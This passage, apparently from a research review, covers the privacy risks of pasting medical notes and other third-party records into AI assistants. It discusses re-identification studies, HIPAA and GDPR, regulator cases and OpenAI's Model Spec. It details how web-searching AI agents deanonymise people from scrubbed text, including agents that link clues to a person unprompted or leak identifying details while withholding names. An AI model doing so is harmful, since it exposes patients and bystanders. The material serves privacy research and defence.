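| Ordinary model, best single order | 12.1% | 44.7% |
| Ordinary model, combined orders | 14.5% | 48.7% |
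| Reasoning model, best single order | 14.5% | 55.0% |
| Reasoning model, combined orders | 15.3% | 57.2% |

Background knowledge improved recovery far more than reasoning and voting did. The reasoning model with combined orders recovered 6.6% of direct identifiers from general knowledge and 81.5% when it had the original notes. Someone who has the originals doesn't need to guess, so the last column is more a stress test than a realistic attack. The percentages also measure recovered details, and a recovered date or place may not lead to a name.

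Clinical notes are rarely public, so most strangers would fall closer to the general-knowledge column, but a friend or colleague of the patient may already know many of the masked facts.

### Clinicians and their own patients

In the best-known test of whether doctors can recognise patients from scrubbed notes, they correctly identified none, although doctors who recently worked on a ward should be good at this. For *Can Physicians Recognize Their Own Patients in De-identified Notes?*, Meystre, Shen and colleagues took the discharge summaries of 86 randomly chosen patients at a veterans' hospital in Salt Lake City and replaced the identifiers with surrogates. One to three months after the patients' stays, 19 doctors from the same department read the summaries, with a senior doctor and a trainee reading each one. Doctors thought they recognised four of the patients (4.65%) from a treatment,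 a diagnosis or a scan, but in each case they gave a wrong name or could not give one.

The study included only 86 patients, so a result of zero is compatible with a true rate as high as 3.4%. Some of the trainees had spent just two weeks in the department during the previous six months, so they may never have met the patients they read about. The study is reassuring about typical patients on a busy ward, but 86 summaries may include few conditions as rare as acromegaly.

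In *Is it possible to recover personal health information*, Grouin, Griffon and Névéol (2015) chose 60 French hospital documents that they expected to be hard to scrub, and let six readers use any tools they had to try to identify the patients. Web searches revealed the hospital but none of the patients, and a reverse telephone directory revealed nothing. A clinician with access to the hospital's records system identified two patients, in 20 and 30 minutes, by combining medical details with real dates that the scrubber had missed. Each of these patients had 15 documents in the collection, and the clinician could not identify anyone from a single document.

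Ford and colleagues describe a Scottish study of discharge summaries in which having multiple records from one patient increased the risk of re-identification. A user who pastes a patient's notes one after another into the same chat recreates that situation.

Staff need much less information to identify a patient when they are choosing among a few current ones. *Designing privacy-friendly digital whiteboards for mediation of clinical progress* describes a simulated ward where a screen showed updates without names, such as a notice that a patient had new X-ray images. The staff could usually tell who it was. One nurse explained that with eight patients on the unit, she would know. The researchers acknowledge that their scenario may have made this easier. Even so, the nurses knew what each patient was waiting for, whereas the doctors in Salt Lake City had to remember one patient out of months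 of admissions, which helps to explain the different results.

### Language models that search the web

Three studies from 2026 test whether a language model with web access can identify people from text. None of them used clinical notes.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, collected the posts of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names and links, and gave the result to an AI agent, a model that can run a series of searches by itself. The agent correctly named 226 of the users (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link a forum account to their real name are easier to find than most.

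They also tried the method on partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published, in which scientists described how they use AI. Of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the agent appeared to identify nine correctly and two wrongly, and gave no name for the other 22. The researchers had no list of the right answers, so they judged the matches by hand.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, avoided this problem by using synthetic interviews with people whose identities they knew. They took 822 people who had identified themselves in public question-and-answer sessions on Reddit, collected facts from web pages those people had linked to, and had a model write a realistic interview with each person about their work. They removed direct identifiers, then tested whether 15 combinations of models and settings could identify the people. The five best combinations correctly named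 47% to 48% of them.

With web search turned off, three open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash) still named 15% to 28% of the people from their training alone. When search was on and the right person appeared in the results, the models named that person 91% of the time, so the main obstacle was finding a page about the person. A stranger with the Safe Harbor version of Dabney's note doesn't know the town, so the search would have to find a page that mentions a head teacher with acromegaly, such as a fundraising appeal or an interview with a patient group.

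Wrong names are also a risk, because an attacker who trusts one could attribute someone's HIV status to a stranger. Among the six strongest combinations, only 18% to 45% of the names offered were correct. When Wen and Li counted only names that the models had marked as high-confidence, 89% to 97% were correct, so an attacker could use these ratings to discard bad guesses.

Everyone in the test had put a lot about themselves online, so Wen and Li warn against treating their results as an estimate for the general population. They also searched for matches to all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews and found 43 (3.4%) that held up after several rounds of checking. This figure is probably closer to the risk for ordinary people who talk about their work, but the correct matches weren't known, so some of the 43 may be wrong and others may have been missed.

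Jiang and colleagues were therefore right that web search helps attackers re-identify people, at least those with a public profile. None of these studies measured how much it helps with the notes of ordinary patients, whose illnesses rarely appear online.

### Masking, false details and instructions

Wen and Li also tested defences on 143 of the interviews, each already solved by at least one model. The table gives the average success rate across 12 combinations of models and settings.

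| Defence | Correctly named |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Masking names, places and similar terms with Presidio | 62.0% |
| The same masking, then paraphrasing | 45.9% |
| Deleting passages chosen by a model trained on earlier attacks | 35.1% |
| Replacing identifying details with false ones | 34.2% |
| Telling the model not to identify anyone | 21.6% |

After masking, at least one model could still identify 85.3% of the people. Presidio changed only 0.42% of the characters, because most clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a job description next to a project and a period of years. "Head teacher of an elementary school" is the same kind of phrase. False details worked better, but some reasoning models detected the contradictions, treated them as transcription errors and still identified the right person.

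The instruction not to identify anyone had the largest effect on average, but the effect varied widely by model. GPT-5.6 Terra, at its highest reasoning setting, never named anybody, while Llama 4 Maverick named someone in 139 of the 143 interviews. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already found the name during its searches. In 58% of them, it still gave details such as the person's occupation and institution, which could be enough for the user to identify them.

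Psychiatric histories are an extreme case of text that identifies people without naming them. Lim and Kim (2026) developed *Anonpsy*, software that breaks a history into symptoms, treatments, diagnoses and the timing of each. It then changes the patient's age and the circumstances around the symptoms, and writes a new history with the same diagnoses and order of events. They tested it on 90 published teaching cases.

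Five psychiatrists read ten of the original cases, then rated the risk of re-identification in two rewritten versions of each on a scale from 1 to 5. Anonpsy's versions averaged 1.54, while versions the same language model wrote without the intermediate breakdown averaged 2.80. In a separate test, psychiatrists identified the diagnoses about equally well from the original and rewritten cases. The raters had just read the originals and nobody tried to find a patient, so the risk ratings measure how closely the rewritten cases resemble the originals.

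Only one Anonpsy case received a 3 from more than one psychiatrist, and no case scored higher. It involved Lyme disease, and both raters explained that colleagues tend to remember such a patient by the rare diagnosis. This fits the causal argument, because the software had to preserve the diagnosis. The approach could suit teaching cases but not referral letters.

### Who might try with one pasted note

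Ford and colleagues know of no case in which anyone has re-identified or harmed a patient through health data shared in the UK. They also cite a US study that found no such harm from leaks and hacks of more than 90 million health records between 2019 and 2021. They conclude that the risk from scrubbed text is very low in a secure environment, where vetted researchers work under supervision and cannot bring in other data. A note pasted into an assistant has none of these protections, and an assistant with web search routinely brings in other data. The lack of known cases is also only mildly reassuring, because a neighbour who recognises a patient has no reason to report it.

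A colleague is most likely to recognise a patient from a few details. At a small clinic like the one in Tarrow Falls, anyone on the staff could identify a head teacher with acromegaly. Many of them could also look up her record, so they would learn little from a scrubbed note. A colleague who can't open the record but shares the receptionist's account or computer poses a greater risk. The risk is greater still in an ordinary workplace, where someone might paste a complaint about one member of a small team.

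Relatives, neighbours and other acquaintances know the life details that scrubbers leave in. Grouin and colleagues call them an important group but could not find a way to test them. They suggest that an acquaintance's chance of identifying a patient might be similar to that of a doctor who had recently treated the patient, but this seems to underestimate the risk. A doctor may see hundreds of patients with similar illnesses, whereas a parent at Dabney's school knows only one head teacher who has been unwell. One of the French documents described a married woman with no job, an old pancreatic disorder, two children in Marseille and one in Corsica. Any friend of the family might recognise her. An acquaintance would first have to see the text, perhaps on a shared screen or through a shared link, but would not need software to identify the patient.

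Data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, have the lists of names that most strangers lack. With a large collection of notes, a broker could do something like the attacks at New York University and Weill Cornell. One note is worth little to a broker, even at a few dollars per search, and the broker would have to obtain it first. A leak of many users' chats would be much more attractive.

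The assistant already has the text and may also have a search tool, so a user needs no skill or special knowledge to try to identify the patient. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, found that AI agents sometimes linked clues to a particular person during harmless tasks without being asked to identify anyone, and did so more often when asked. A provider can train its own assistant to refuse, but it cannot enforce this on an open-weight model that someone runs at home. The assistant also has to refuse before searching the web, because the search would send the patient's details to another company.

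## Who is legally responsible for pasted data

US health privacy law depends mainly on who holds a record, and European law on whether the record describes an identifiable person. The same text can therefore be closely or barely regulated, depending on who pastes it. In the first of four cases, Dr. Pruett pastes Dabney's note into an assistant that the clinic has under contract. In the second, he uses his own ChatGPT account. In the third, Dabney's daughter pastes a hospital letter to find out what it means. In the fourth, a manager at the school district pastes Dabney's sick note and asks how much leave to allow.

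### The four cases under HIPAA

HIPAA binds covered entities, which are health plans, the clearinghouses that convert billing data, and healthcare providers that bill insurers electronically. It also binds their business associates, the outside companies that handle protected health information for them. Only HHS and state attorneys general can enforce it, so a patient can complain but cannot sue under HIPAA itself.

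In the first case, the clinic may share the note with the AI company because the two have signed a business associate agreement. The agreement must set out what the company may do with PHI and require it to protect the data, report breaches and hold its subcontractors to the same terms. When the contract ends, the company must return or destroy the PHI if feasible. HHS can penalise the company directly for misuse or poor security.

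An agreement doesn't make every paste lawful, because HIPAA generally limits a disclosure to the minimum necessary for its purpose. Records sent to another healthcare provider for treatment are exempt, but an AI company isn't a provider, so Pruett should probably leave out the husband's HIV status if the specialist doesn't need it. HHS treats family medical history in a patient's file as information about the patient, and only the patient can ask to see or correct it. On that reasoning, only Dabney has those rights over the line about her husband's HIV.

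With a personal account there is no agreement, so the paste is an unauthorised disclosure. The clinic is responsible because Pruett is part of its workforce. HIPAA presumes a breach unless the clinic can show a low probability that the PHI has been compromised. If it can't, it must tell Dabney within 60 days of discovering the breach and report it to HHS.

OpenAI's position in this second case is less clear. HHS's 2016 guidance on cloud computing treats a company that stores PHI for a covered entity as a business associate even if nobody signed an agreement. A company that did not know it had PHI gets a chance to comply, or to return or destroy the data. It is debatable whether a doctor's personal account stores the note "for" the clinic.

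HIPAA binds neither the daughter nor OpenAI in the third case. The hospital had to protect the letter while holding it, but HIPAA does not cover the copy the hospital gave to Dabney. OpenAI must still keep the promises in its privacy policy, which the Federal Trade Commission can enforce, and state privacy laws may add duties.

HIPAA does not cover the manager either, because it does not apply to employers in their role as employers. Even a hospital's personnel files are not protected health information under HIPAA. But if employers obtain medical information by asking employees about their health, the Americans with Disabilities Act requires them to keep it confidential and file it separately from other personnel records. This requirement would probably cover a sick note that the district demanded.

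Proper de-identification matters most when Pruett uses a personal account, because HIPAA then permits what would otherwise be a violation. If the text goes into the clinic's own tool, the agreement no longer has to cover it. The daughter and the manager were never bound by HIPAA, so de-identification does not change their position under it. HIPAA also does not stop a stranger from trying to identify the person in a de-identified note, although some states have laws against this.

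### The same cases under European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable living person, whoever holds it. It gives most duties to the controller, which decides why and how to use the data. A processor handles data on a controller's instructions. The table shows who would probably hold each role if all four people were in Europe and the manager used a consumer assistant.

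| Who pastes | Controller for the pasting | Role of the AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor, contracted tool | The clinic | Processor |
| Doctor, personal account | The clinic | Controller for its own uses, such as training |
| Daughter | Nobody, if the household exemption applies | Controller for its own uses |
| Manager | The employer | Controller for its own uses |

The GDPR requires a legal ground for every use of personal data, and it bans the use of health data unless a listed exception also applies. One exception covers care by professionals with a duty of secrecy, so the clinic can use the contracted tool if its processing contract is suitable. Another covers what employers must do under employment law. This allows the manager to record sick leave, but it would be hard to argue that doing so required a consumer chatbot.

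The household exemption covers people acting in a purely personal or household capacity. The EU Court of Justice reads it narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a church volunteer in Sweden wrote on her website that a colleague had injured her foot and was on part-time medical leave. The court classed this as health data. It refused the exemption because anyone on the internet could read the page. The daughter's private chat is probably exempt, but she could lose the exemption if she published the chat through a shared link.

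Regulators do not always make this distinction clearly. In February 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, the AP, warned users of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek that entering information about other people could break privacy law, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch privacy watchdog warns about uploading info to DeepSeek* (2025). The warning is right for someone at work, but too broad for a relative asking a question at home.

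The exemption protects the daughter but not the company. Google's stated ground for processing data about others, legitimate interests, is not enough by itself for health data, because it isn't one of the exceptions that allow such data to be processed. The GDPR also requires a controller that gets data about a person from somebody else to inform that person, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. An AI company with no contact details for Dabney has an obvious reason to rely on that exception, so she might never learn that her information was pasted.

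Europe's GDPR also has a different test for de-identification, with no list like Safe Harbor's. Data is anonymous, and outside the GDPR, only if nobody can identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. The Safe Harbor version of Dabney's note keeps her job and her diagnosis, so it would probably still be personal data. A pseudonymised note, in which the clinic replaces her name with a code and keeps the key separately, would probably also be personal data, at least for the clinic. Until 2025 it was less certain whether such a note was personal data for a company without the key.

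### Personal data for one holder but not another

The court addressed this in *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. It passed some comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form. Several people complained that the SRB had never told them Deloitte would receive their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them, but a lower court annulled the EDPS's decision.

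The Court of Justice of the EU's *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025) sets out three findings:

- A personal opinion relates to the person who holds it, so the EDPS did not have to analyse the content or effects of each comment.
- Pseudonymised data is not personal data for everyone in all cases. If pseudonymisation really prevents a recipient from identifying people, the data may not be personal for that recipient.
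- The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on what the organisation collecting it can identify, at the time of collection. The SRB therefore had to mention Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

The court did not decide whether Deloitte could identify the commenters, and sent the case back to the lower court. It was interpreting the regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data as the GDPR does. Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) welcomes the ruling as helpful for AI training but stresses that the law still applies to the organisation that discloses the data.

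A European clinic that sends a coded version of Dabney's note to an AI company would therefore still be handling her personal data and would have to tell her about the recipient, but the company might not be handling personal data. However, an AI company may know more than Deloitte did. If the note comes from an account in the name of a doctor in Tarrow Falls, the account reveals the town that the clinic removed, and a web search could then identify her. The ruling is much more likely to free a company from the GDPR for routine notes than for a note about a head teacher with acromegaly. As search agents get better at identifying people, more coded text could count as personal data again.

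### The proposal to change the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a version of this idea to the GDPR's definition of personal data, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation merely because someone else could identify the person. As of December 2026, the proposal has not become law and the existing definition still applies.

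Member states resisted the change early. A draft of 20 February 2026 removed the new definition (IAPP, *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, 2026). A September draft brought part of the idea back elsewhere in the text. It would have left the general definition alone but stated that pseudonymised data is not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual (Tar, *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, 2026).

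The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), it keeps the current definition of personal data and adds wording on pseudonymisation and on when someone counts as identifiable. The EU's data protection authorities had opposed the Commission's version. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, quotes the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warning that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The European Parliament has yet to agree its position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February. Parliament, the Council and the Commission can negotiate a final text only after that.

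Another part of the Council's text, which could matter more for pasted documents, would let companies train AI on personal data, even without pseudonymising it, where they have a legitimate interest. People would keep a right to object. The text also includes an exception, with safeguards, for sensitive data in developing and operating AI systems. The campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), argues that the clause would make almost any AI use lawful, including the use of old chats and data about people who were never an AI company's customers.

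"Almost any" is too broad a reading by noyb, a campaign group, since companies would still have to respect the right to object and meet the GDPR's other duties. But noyb is right that the clause would affect third parties, few of whom would know to object.

### A child protection report in Victoria

Regulators have begun to deal with cases, most involving staff who used consumer tools at work. The fullest account is *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) by OVIC, the information commissioner's office in the Australian state of Victoria. A child protection worker in the state had used ChatGPT to draft a report for the Children's Court about a young child whose parents faced charges for sexual offences. The court uses such reports to decide whether a child can safely live at home.

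The worker admitted using ChatGPT but denied entering personal information. Neither the department nor OVIC could check, because an employer's logs show visits to the site but not what users type. OVIC concluded on the balance of probabilities that the worker had entered names and other details of the child, the parents and a carer. Names appeared often in the passages that looked machine-written, and colleagues said the worker had typed in clients' names when demonstrating the tool. Since the worker used ChatGPT to save time, OVIC doubted that they had removed every identifier and put each one back afterwards.

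The paste also made the record less accurate. The father had used one of the child's dolls for sexual purposes, and the report mentioned the doll again as evidence that the parents provided "age-appropriate toys". A manager signed off on the report. About a week later, a department lawyer noticed the odd language, and the department replaced the report. OVIC found that the errors had not changed any decision about the child.

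OVIC held the department responsible, rather than OpenAI or the worker, who had resigned. The department had general policies on privacy and technology, but no rules or training on generative AI and no technical limits on its use. OVIC found serious breaches of two state privacy principles, on accuracy and security. The problem extended beyond one report. The department's own review found signs of ChatGPT use in 100 cases handled by the worker's unit over a year. Nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of the workforce, had visited the ChatGPT site in six months.

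OVIC then issued a notice requiring six actions. The department had to order child protection staff not to use such tools and block 15 named tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grammarly. It also had to look regularly for similar tools to block, keep staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot, confirm each step to OVIC and report four times on how well the measures worked. The blocks had to stay in place until 5 November 2026. The department had already issued guidance before the notice, and OVIC considered it broadly suitable but thought guidance alone was too weak for child protection.

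The department accepted the two breaches but argued that the report had not found that staff were generating content for sensitive work. OVIC replied that it had found this. OVIC also rejected the assumption behind the worker's defence, that text stops being personal information once names are removed.

### A Dutch general practice and flood victims in New South Wales

In August 2024 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) published a notice about data breaches caused by staff using chatbots. In one case, an employee of a general practice entered patients' medical data into a chatbot, against the practice's rules. The law firm Alston & Bird describes a second case from the notice, in which a telecoms employee entered a file that included customers' addresses.

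The AP put responsibility on the organisations. Privacy-Web's *Let op gebruik AI chatbot kan leiden tot datalekken* reports that it is a data breach if employees enter personal data into a chatbot against their employer's instructions. If the employer's policy allows it, it is not a breach, but it is often still unlawful, so a practice can't solve the problem simply by permitting the chatbot. The notice was a warning that neither named the practice nor ordered it to do anything. But a breach can bring further duties, and Nienke Kingma of the law firm Pinsent Masons pointed out that organisations may be fined for failing to report one.

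In the largest of these cases, someone working for the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT between 12 and 15 March 2025. The authority first called this person a former contractor and later a former temporary staff member. The spreadsheet had 10 columns and more than 12,000 rows about people who had applied for help with flood-prone homes. It included names, addresses, dates of birth and some health information, but no passport, tax or driver's licence numbers. The authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach* puts the number of people affected at 2,031. The public learned of the upload more than six months later, when iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT* gave an early estimate of up to 3,000 people.

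The authority apologised, contacted the people concerned and notified the state's Privacy Commissioner. An independent review found weaknesses in its governance, training and data security. The authority has since limited manual downloads from its main systems and introduced controls that block uploads of personal information to AI tools. It took these measures itself, and its account mentions no order from the commissioner.

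The authority also reports no evidence that the data is public or that an outsider has accessed it. This eases concern about criminals, but OpenAI did receive the spreadsheet. Neither Australian account faults OpenAI for accepting the 12,000 rows of data or ChatGPT for not questioning them.

### The order to hand over 20 million chats

Text can also reach people outside the company that first receives it. The New York Times and other publishers, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to give them a random sample of 20 million consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI had to remove identifying details first, and a protective order limits who may see the chats and for what purpose.

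OpenAI objected that almost none of the chats related to the case, and offered to search the sample and hand over only those that did. On 5 January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order. He found that the smaller sample, the removal of identifiers and the protective order were enough to protect users' privacy. He also distinguished the chats from secretly recorded phone calls, because users had voluntarily submitted their messages to OpenAI.

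That last argument does not work for third parties, who submitted nothing. The sample almost certainly contains many emails, letters and medical notes about people who have no account and no reason to follow the lawsuit. The order's use of "de-identified" does not mean that the chats meet either HIPAA standard.

The type of account a person uses can matter a lot. The sample came from consumer chats and left out business customers, so it could include a note that a doctor pasted through a personal account in 2024, but not the same note pasted into a hospital's enterprise tool. OpenAI has tens of billions of logs, so any one note is unlikely to be in the sample, and the protective order makes further spread unlikely. But neither the doctor nor the patient could have predicted this use when the doctor pasted the note.

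### Whether the assistant must warn

None of these laws or orders requires an assistant to warn users before or after they paste a document about somebody else. HIPAA requires a business associate to protect PHI and report breaches, but not to question what a doctor sends. The GDPR requires controllers to build data protection into the design of their products. A regulator could argue that a consumer assistant should warn people about health data, but the text doesn't mention such warnings. The EU's AI Act requires companies to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, but this doesn't protect the people described in a pasted document.

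Employer training is the closest thing to a required warning. HIPAA requires a clinic to train its workforce on privacy, and OVIC faulted the Victorian department for not teaching its staff about the risks of generative AI. No employer is training the daughter for this task, so whether anyone warns her depends on how the company designed its assistant.

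## What assistants are told to do with other people's data, and what they do

No law requires an assistant to comment on the people in a pasted document, so its behaviour depends on the developer's instructions and how well the model follows them. OpenAI publishes its instructions as the Model Spec and trains its models to follow them. Researchers have also tested, mostly in simulated offices, what models do with private text already given to them.

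### OpenAI's two rules

One rule in the October 2025 version of the Model Spec that matters for pasted records is that the model should not answer requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online (OpenAI, 2025). What counts as private depends partly on context. The model may give a user the office phone number of the mayor of Toronto, but not her personal mobile number. If a user wants the home addresses and Social Security numbers of a company's employees, the model should decline and suggest another way to approach the company.

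The other rule covers text the user supplies. The model should translate, summarise, classify, reformat or correct it, even if it contains material the model would normally withhold. In OpenAI's example, a user attaches an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. The correct response is the spreadsheet, with no remark about the alumni's privacy, and a refusal counts as a violation.

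Both rules have the highest level of authority, so neither users nor companies that build products on the models can override them. The table applies them to requests about Dabney's note. The results are inferences from the wording and the examples.

| Request | Likely result under the 2025 rules |
|---|---|
| Translate the note into Spanish | The model translates all of it |
| Copy the patient's name and phone number into a spreadsheet | The model does so, as with the alumni directory |
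| Find the patient's home address online | The model refuses, because the address is private and not in the note |
| Name the head teacher in a scrubbed copy | The model refuses, because her name would be new private information |
| Draft an email to the school about her absence | The model drafts it, with little guidance on what to leave out |

OpenAI reasons that a user who already has a text can do little extra harm with a translated or tidied copy, and that many simpler tools could produce one. It also points to legitimate uses, such as content moderation. OpenAI says the model should assume that the user has the right to supply the text, because its terms of use forbid using the service to violate other people's rights. It concedes that the model often lacks the context to judge this. It says it may handle misuse in other ways, such as blocking certain requests, monitoring for unusual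 activity and responding to reports.

The argument about added harm is sound for many pasted documents. A daughter who asks an assistant to translate her mother's hospital letter learns only what the letter already contained. Refusing would deny her help without protecting anyone, since the provider already has the letter. The assumption about rights is weaker, because people don't always follow the terms of use they agree to. The child protection worker in Victoria had no permission to paste clients' names into ChatGPT, but a model following this rule would have responded as if the worker did.

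A third party cannot object through the document itself. OpenAI gives no authority to instructions in quoted text or attachments unless someone with authority tells the model to follow them. This protects users from malicious commands hidden in a web page or file. But it also means the model does not have to obey a line at the top of a hospital letter forbidding further disclosure, even though obeying it would rarely be dangerous.

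### Where the reasoning weakens

The argument about added harm assumes the answer contains nothing the user lacked. That assumption is false if the user has a medical note with the patient's name removed and wants the name. OpenAI partly addresses this by telling the model not to add disallowed material or infer missing parts of the supplied text.

The rules are harder to apply when the text is complete and the user wants a conclusion from it. Suppose a man pastes six months of a colleague's emails and asks whether she is pregnant. He was entitled to read every email, and the rule on supplied text permits analysis as well as translation. But the answer would be new private information, which the privacy rule forbids. When two top-level rules conflict, OpenAI tells the model to do nothing, which suggests a refusal. But the model first has to detect that it has moved from summarising to inferring,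 and the boundary between them is vague.

A summary can also add to the risk even when the assistant infers nothing. A manager may have access to thousands of team messages and never read most of them. An assistant could collect every mention of one employee's health in a minute or two. Simpler tools could already turn a directory into a spreadsheet, but they were much worse at finding scattered mentions like these.

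Memory weakens the argument too, since the assistant may bring up a detail long after the user supplied it.

The argument also covers only the user, although many people paste a document to help them write to somebody else. The school district does not have Dabney's note, so an email based on it could reveal a great deal to the district. OpenAI's rule on supplied text covers information but not actions, so it would not justify an AI agent in sending the note to anyone. But a user who asks for a draft and then sends it achieves the same result, and what the model puts in the draft largely determines how much the recipient learns.

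### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, announcing principles for users aged 13 to 17 in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). A broader revision followed on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the rules now rest on five values, including care and minimising harm. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. The people affected by a request could well include those in a pasted document.

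The most relevant addition to OpenAI's Model Spec is a section on how the model should use context, which includes earlier chats, saved memories, files and tool results. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that the model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". It should weigh the benefit against risks such as outdated information or the wrong audience. It should also distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and either ask or state its assumption when something is sensitive or unclear. If the user asks how it used context, it must answer fully and accurately.

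The new section uses contextual integrity, the theory that sharing information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. In OpenAI's example, a user who once told the model that she was pregnant now wants it to draft a message to her colleagues. The draft must not reveal the pregnancy.

This addresses two of the weaknesses in the earlier reasoning, memory and passing information on, but the example is about the user's own secret. She has more reason to check the draft for that than for a cousin's diagnosis she pasted in March. Cornelißen recommends that teams keep other people's personal data out of an assistant's memory altogether.

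Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the rule on supplied text has probably survived in some form. Two changes he describes could affect third parties. When OpenAI explains the purpose of its highest-level rules, it now puts more emphasis on the exposure of private personal information and less on physical harm. Mowshowitz considers this a bad change, although most of the main elements remain. OpenAI also now lets users explicitly override the rule on controlling the side effects of a model's actions. One such side effect could be an agent sending an email to too many people.

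Anthropic's counterpart to the Model Spec is its constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules. That approach probably leaves more to the model's judgment in a case like Dabney's. Written rules also only state what a company intends, and OpenAI acknowledged in both 2025 and 2026 that the models in its products do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

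### Contextual integrity, applied to one line of the note

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed contextual integrity in 2004, and most tests of how language models handle private text now use it. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) lists the five parts of an information flow: the person the information is about (the subject), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. Changing any one of these can make a flow inappropriate.

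The table follows one line of Dabney's note. The subject is always her husband, and the type of information is always his HIV status.

| Sender | Recipient | Terms | Does it fit the norms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dabney | Dr. Pruett | In confidence, for her own care | Yes |
| The clinic | The endocrinologist | In confidence, for her own care | Only if the specialist needs it |
| The receptionist | An AI company, through a personal account | The company's consumer terms | Probably not |
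| The clinic | The school district | To explain an absence | No |

A filter based only on sensitive words would treat all four rows alike. A rule based only on whether the sender already had the information would do the same, because every sender in the table has it.

Applying the theory requires knowing the norms, which people mostly learn from experience. Patients know roughly what doctors do with private information, but there is no long-standing custom for what a receptionist may tell a chatbot, and the receptionist and the husband might disagree about it. People agree more, though not completely, about ordinary office life. In a study by Fu and colleagues, human annotators checked labels for what a workplace message should include and leave out, and agreed with 82.5% to 95% of them.

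### Noticing the other people

The usual five parts include only one subject, but Dabney's note has two. Her husband's position is an example of interdependent privacy, in which one person's privacy depends on what others choose to share. Anyone who uploads a contact list, for instance, exposes everyone in it. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models recognise such situations. It cites a real chat in which a journalist pasted WhatsApp messages containing other people's information to get help with an article.

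The researchers took descriptions of privacy-sensitive situations from PrivacyLens, an earlier benchmark, and had a language model rewrite them so that the data concerned several people. This produced 97 usable scenarios, involving data such as group photos, shared calendars and meeting notes. Each scenario introduces the people, describes the data one of them holds and ends with a vague instruction to share something. The researchers held back a sentence stating what sharing would reveal about the others.

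They then asked eight open-weight models nine questions, each worded in five ways. Seven questions were about the facts of the scenario, including who else the data described. The eighth was whether the data belonged to several people jointly, and the ninth was whether sharing it would be appropriate. Two other language models graded the answers.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Recognising that several people own the data | Six of eight models scored above 90% |
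| Identifying the other people it describes | Seven of eight scored below 74% |
| Judging whether sharing is appropriate | Five of eight scored below 77% |

The correct answer to the sharing question is always "no", which is a serious flaw. A model that objected to every disclosure would score 100% and be useless as an assistant. High scores on the ownership question are not very informative either, because the answer is always "yes". A fair test of judgment would include scenarios in which sharing is harmless, such as sending a group photo to the people in it.

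Identifying the other people is a better test because the answer differs between scenarios. Most of the models did poorly at it. A model could easily recognise Dabney's note as a sensitive medical record but miss that it is also about her husband.

All eight models, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, also wrote the scenarios, although Hussain and colleagues checked for bias with scenarios written by Claude. They avoided specialised professional settings, so the results are more relevant to a relative or a flatmate than to a clinic. The models' answers to the questions specific to interdependent privacy also varied a good deal with the wording.

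PrivacyLens found that models' answers to questions about privacy did not reliably predict what they disclosed during a task. More recent benchmarks therefore give the model private text and a task, then check what it writes.

### Drafting messages at work

Fu and colleagues, several of whom work at Microsoft, simulated an office in which an AI agent searches a user's email, chats, calendar and meeting records and then writes to someone. In each of the 125 tasks, the agent could find four items that the recipient needed and four that the recipient should not see. GPT-5.2 generated the items and simulated the office tools. A language model judged which items appeared in the final message, and agreed with human judges 83% to 91% of the time.

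The table gives averages for six of the nine models. Every task had equal numbers of sensitive and necessary items, so the last column divides the first column by the third to show how selective each model was.

| Model | Sensitive items leaked | Tasks with any leak | Necessary items included | Leaked per 100 necessary items included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
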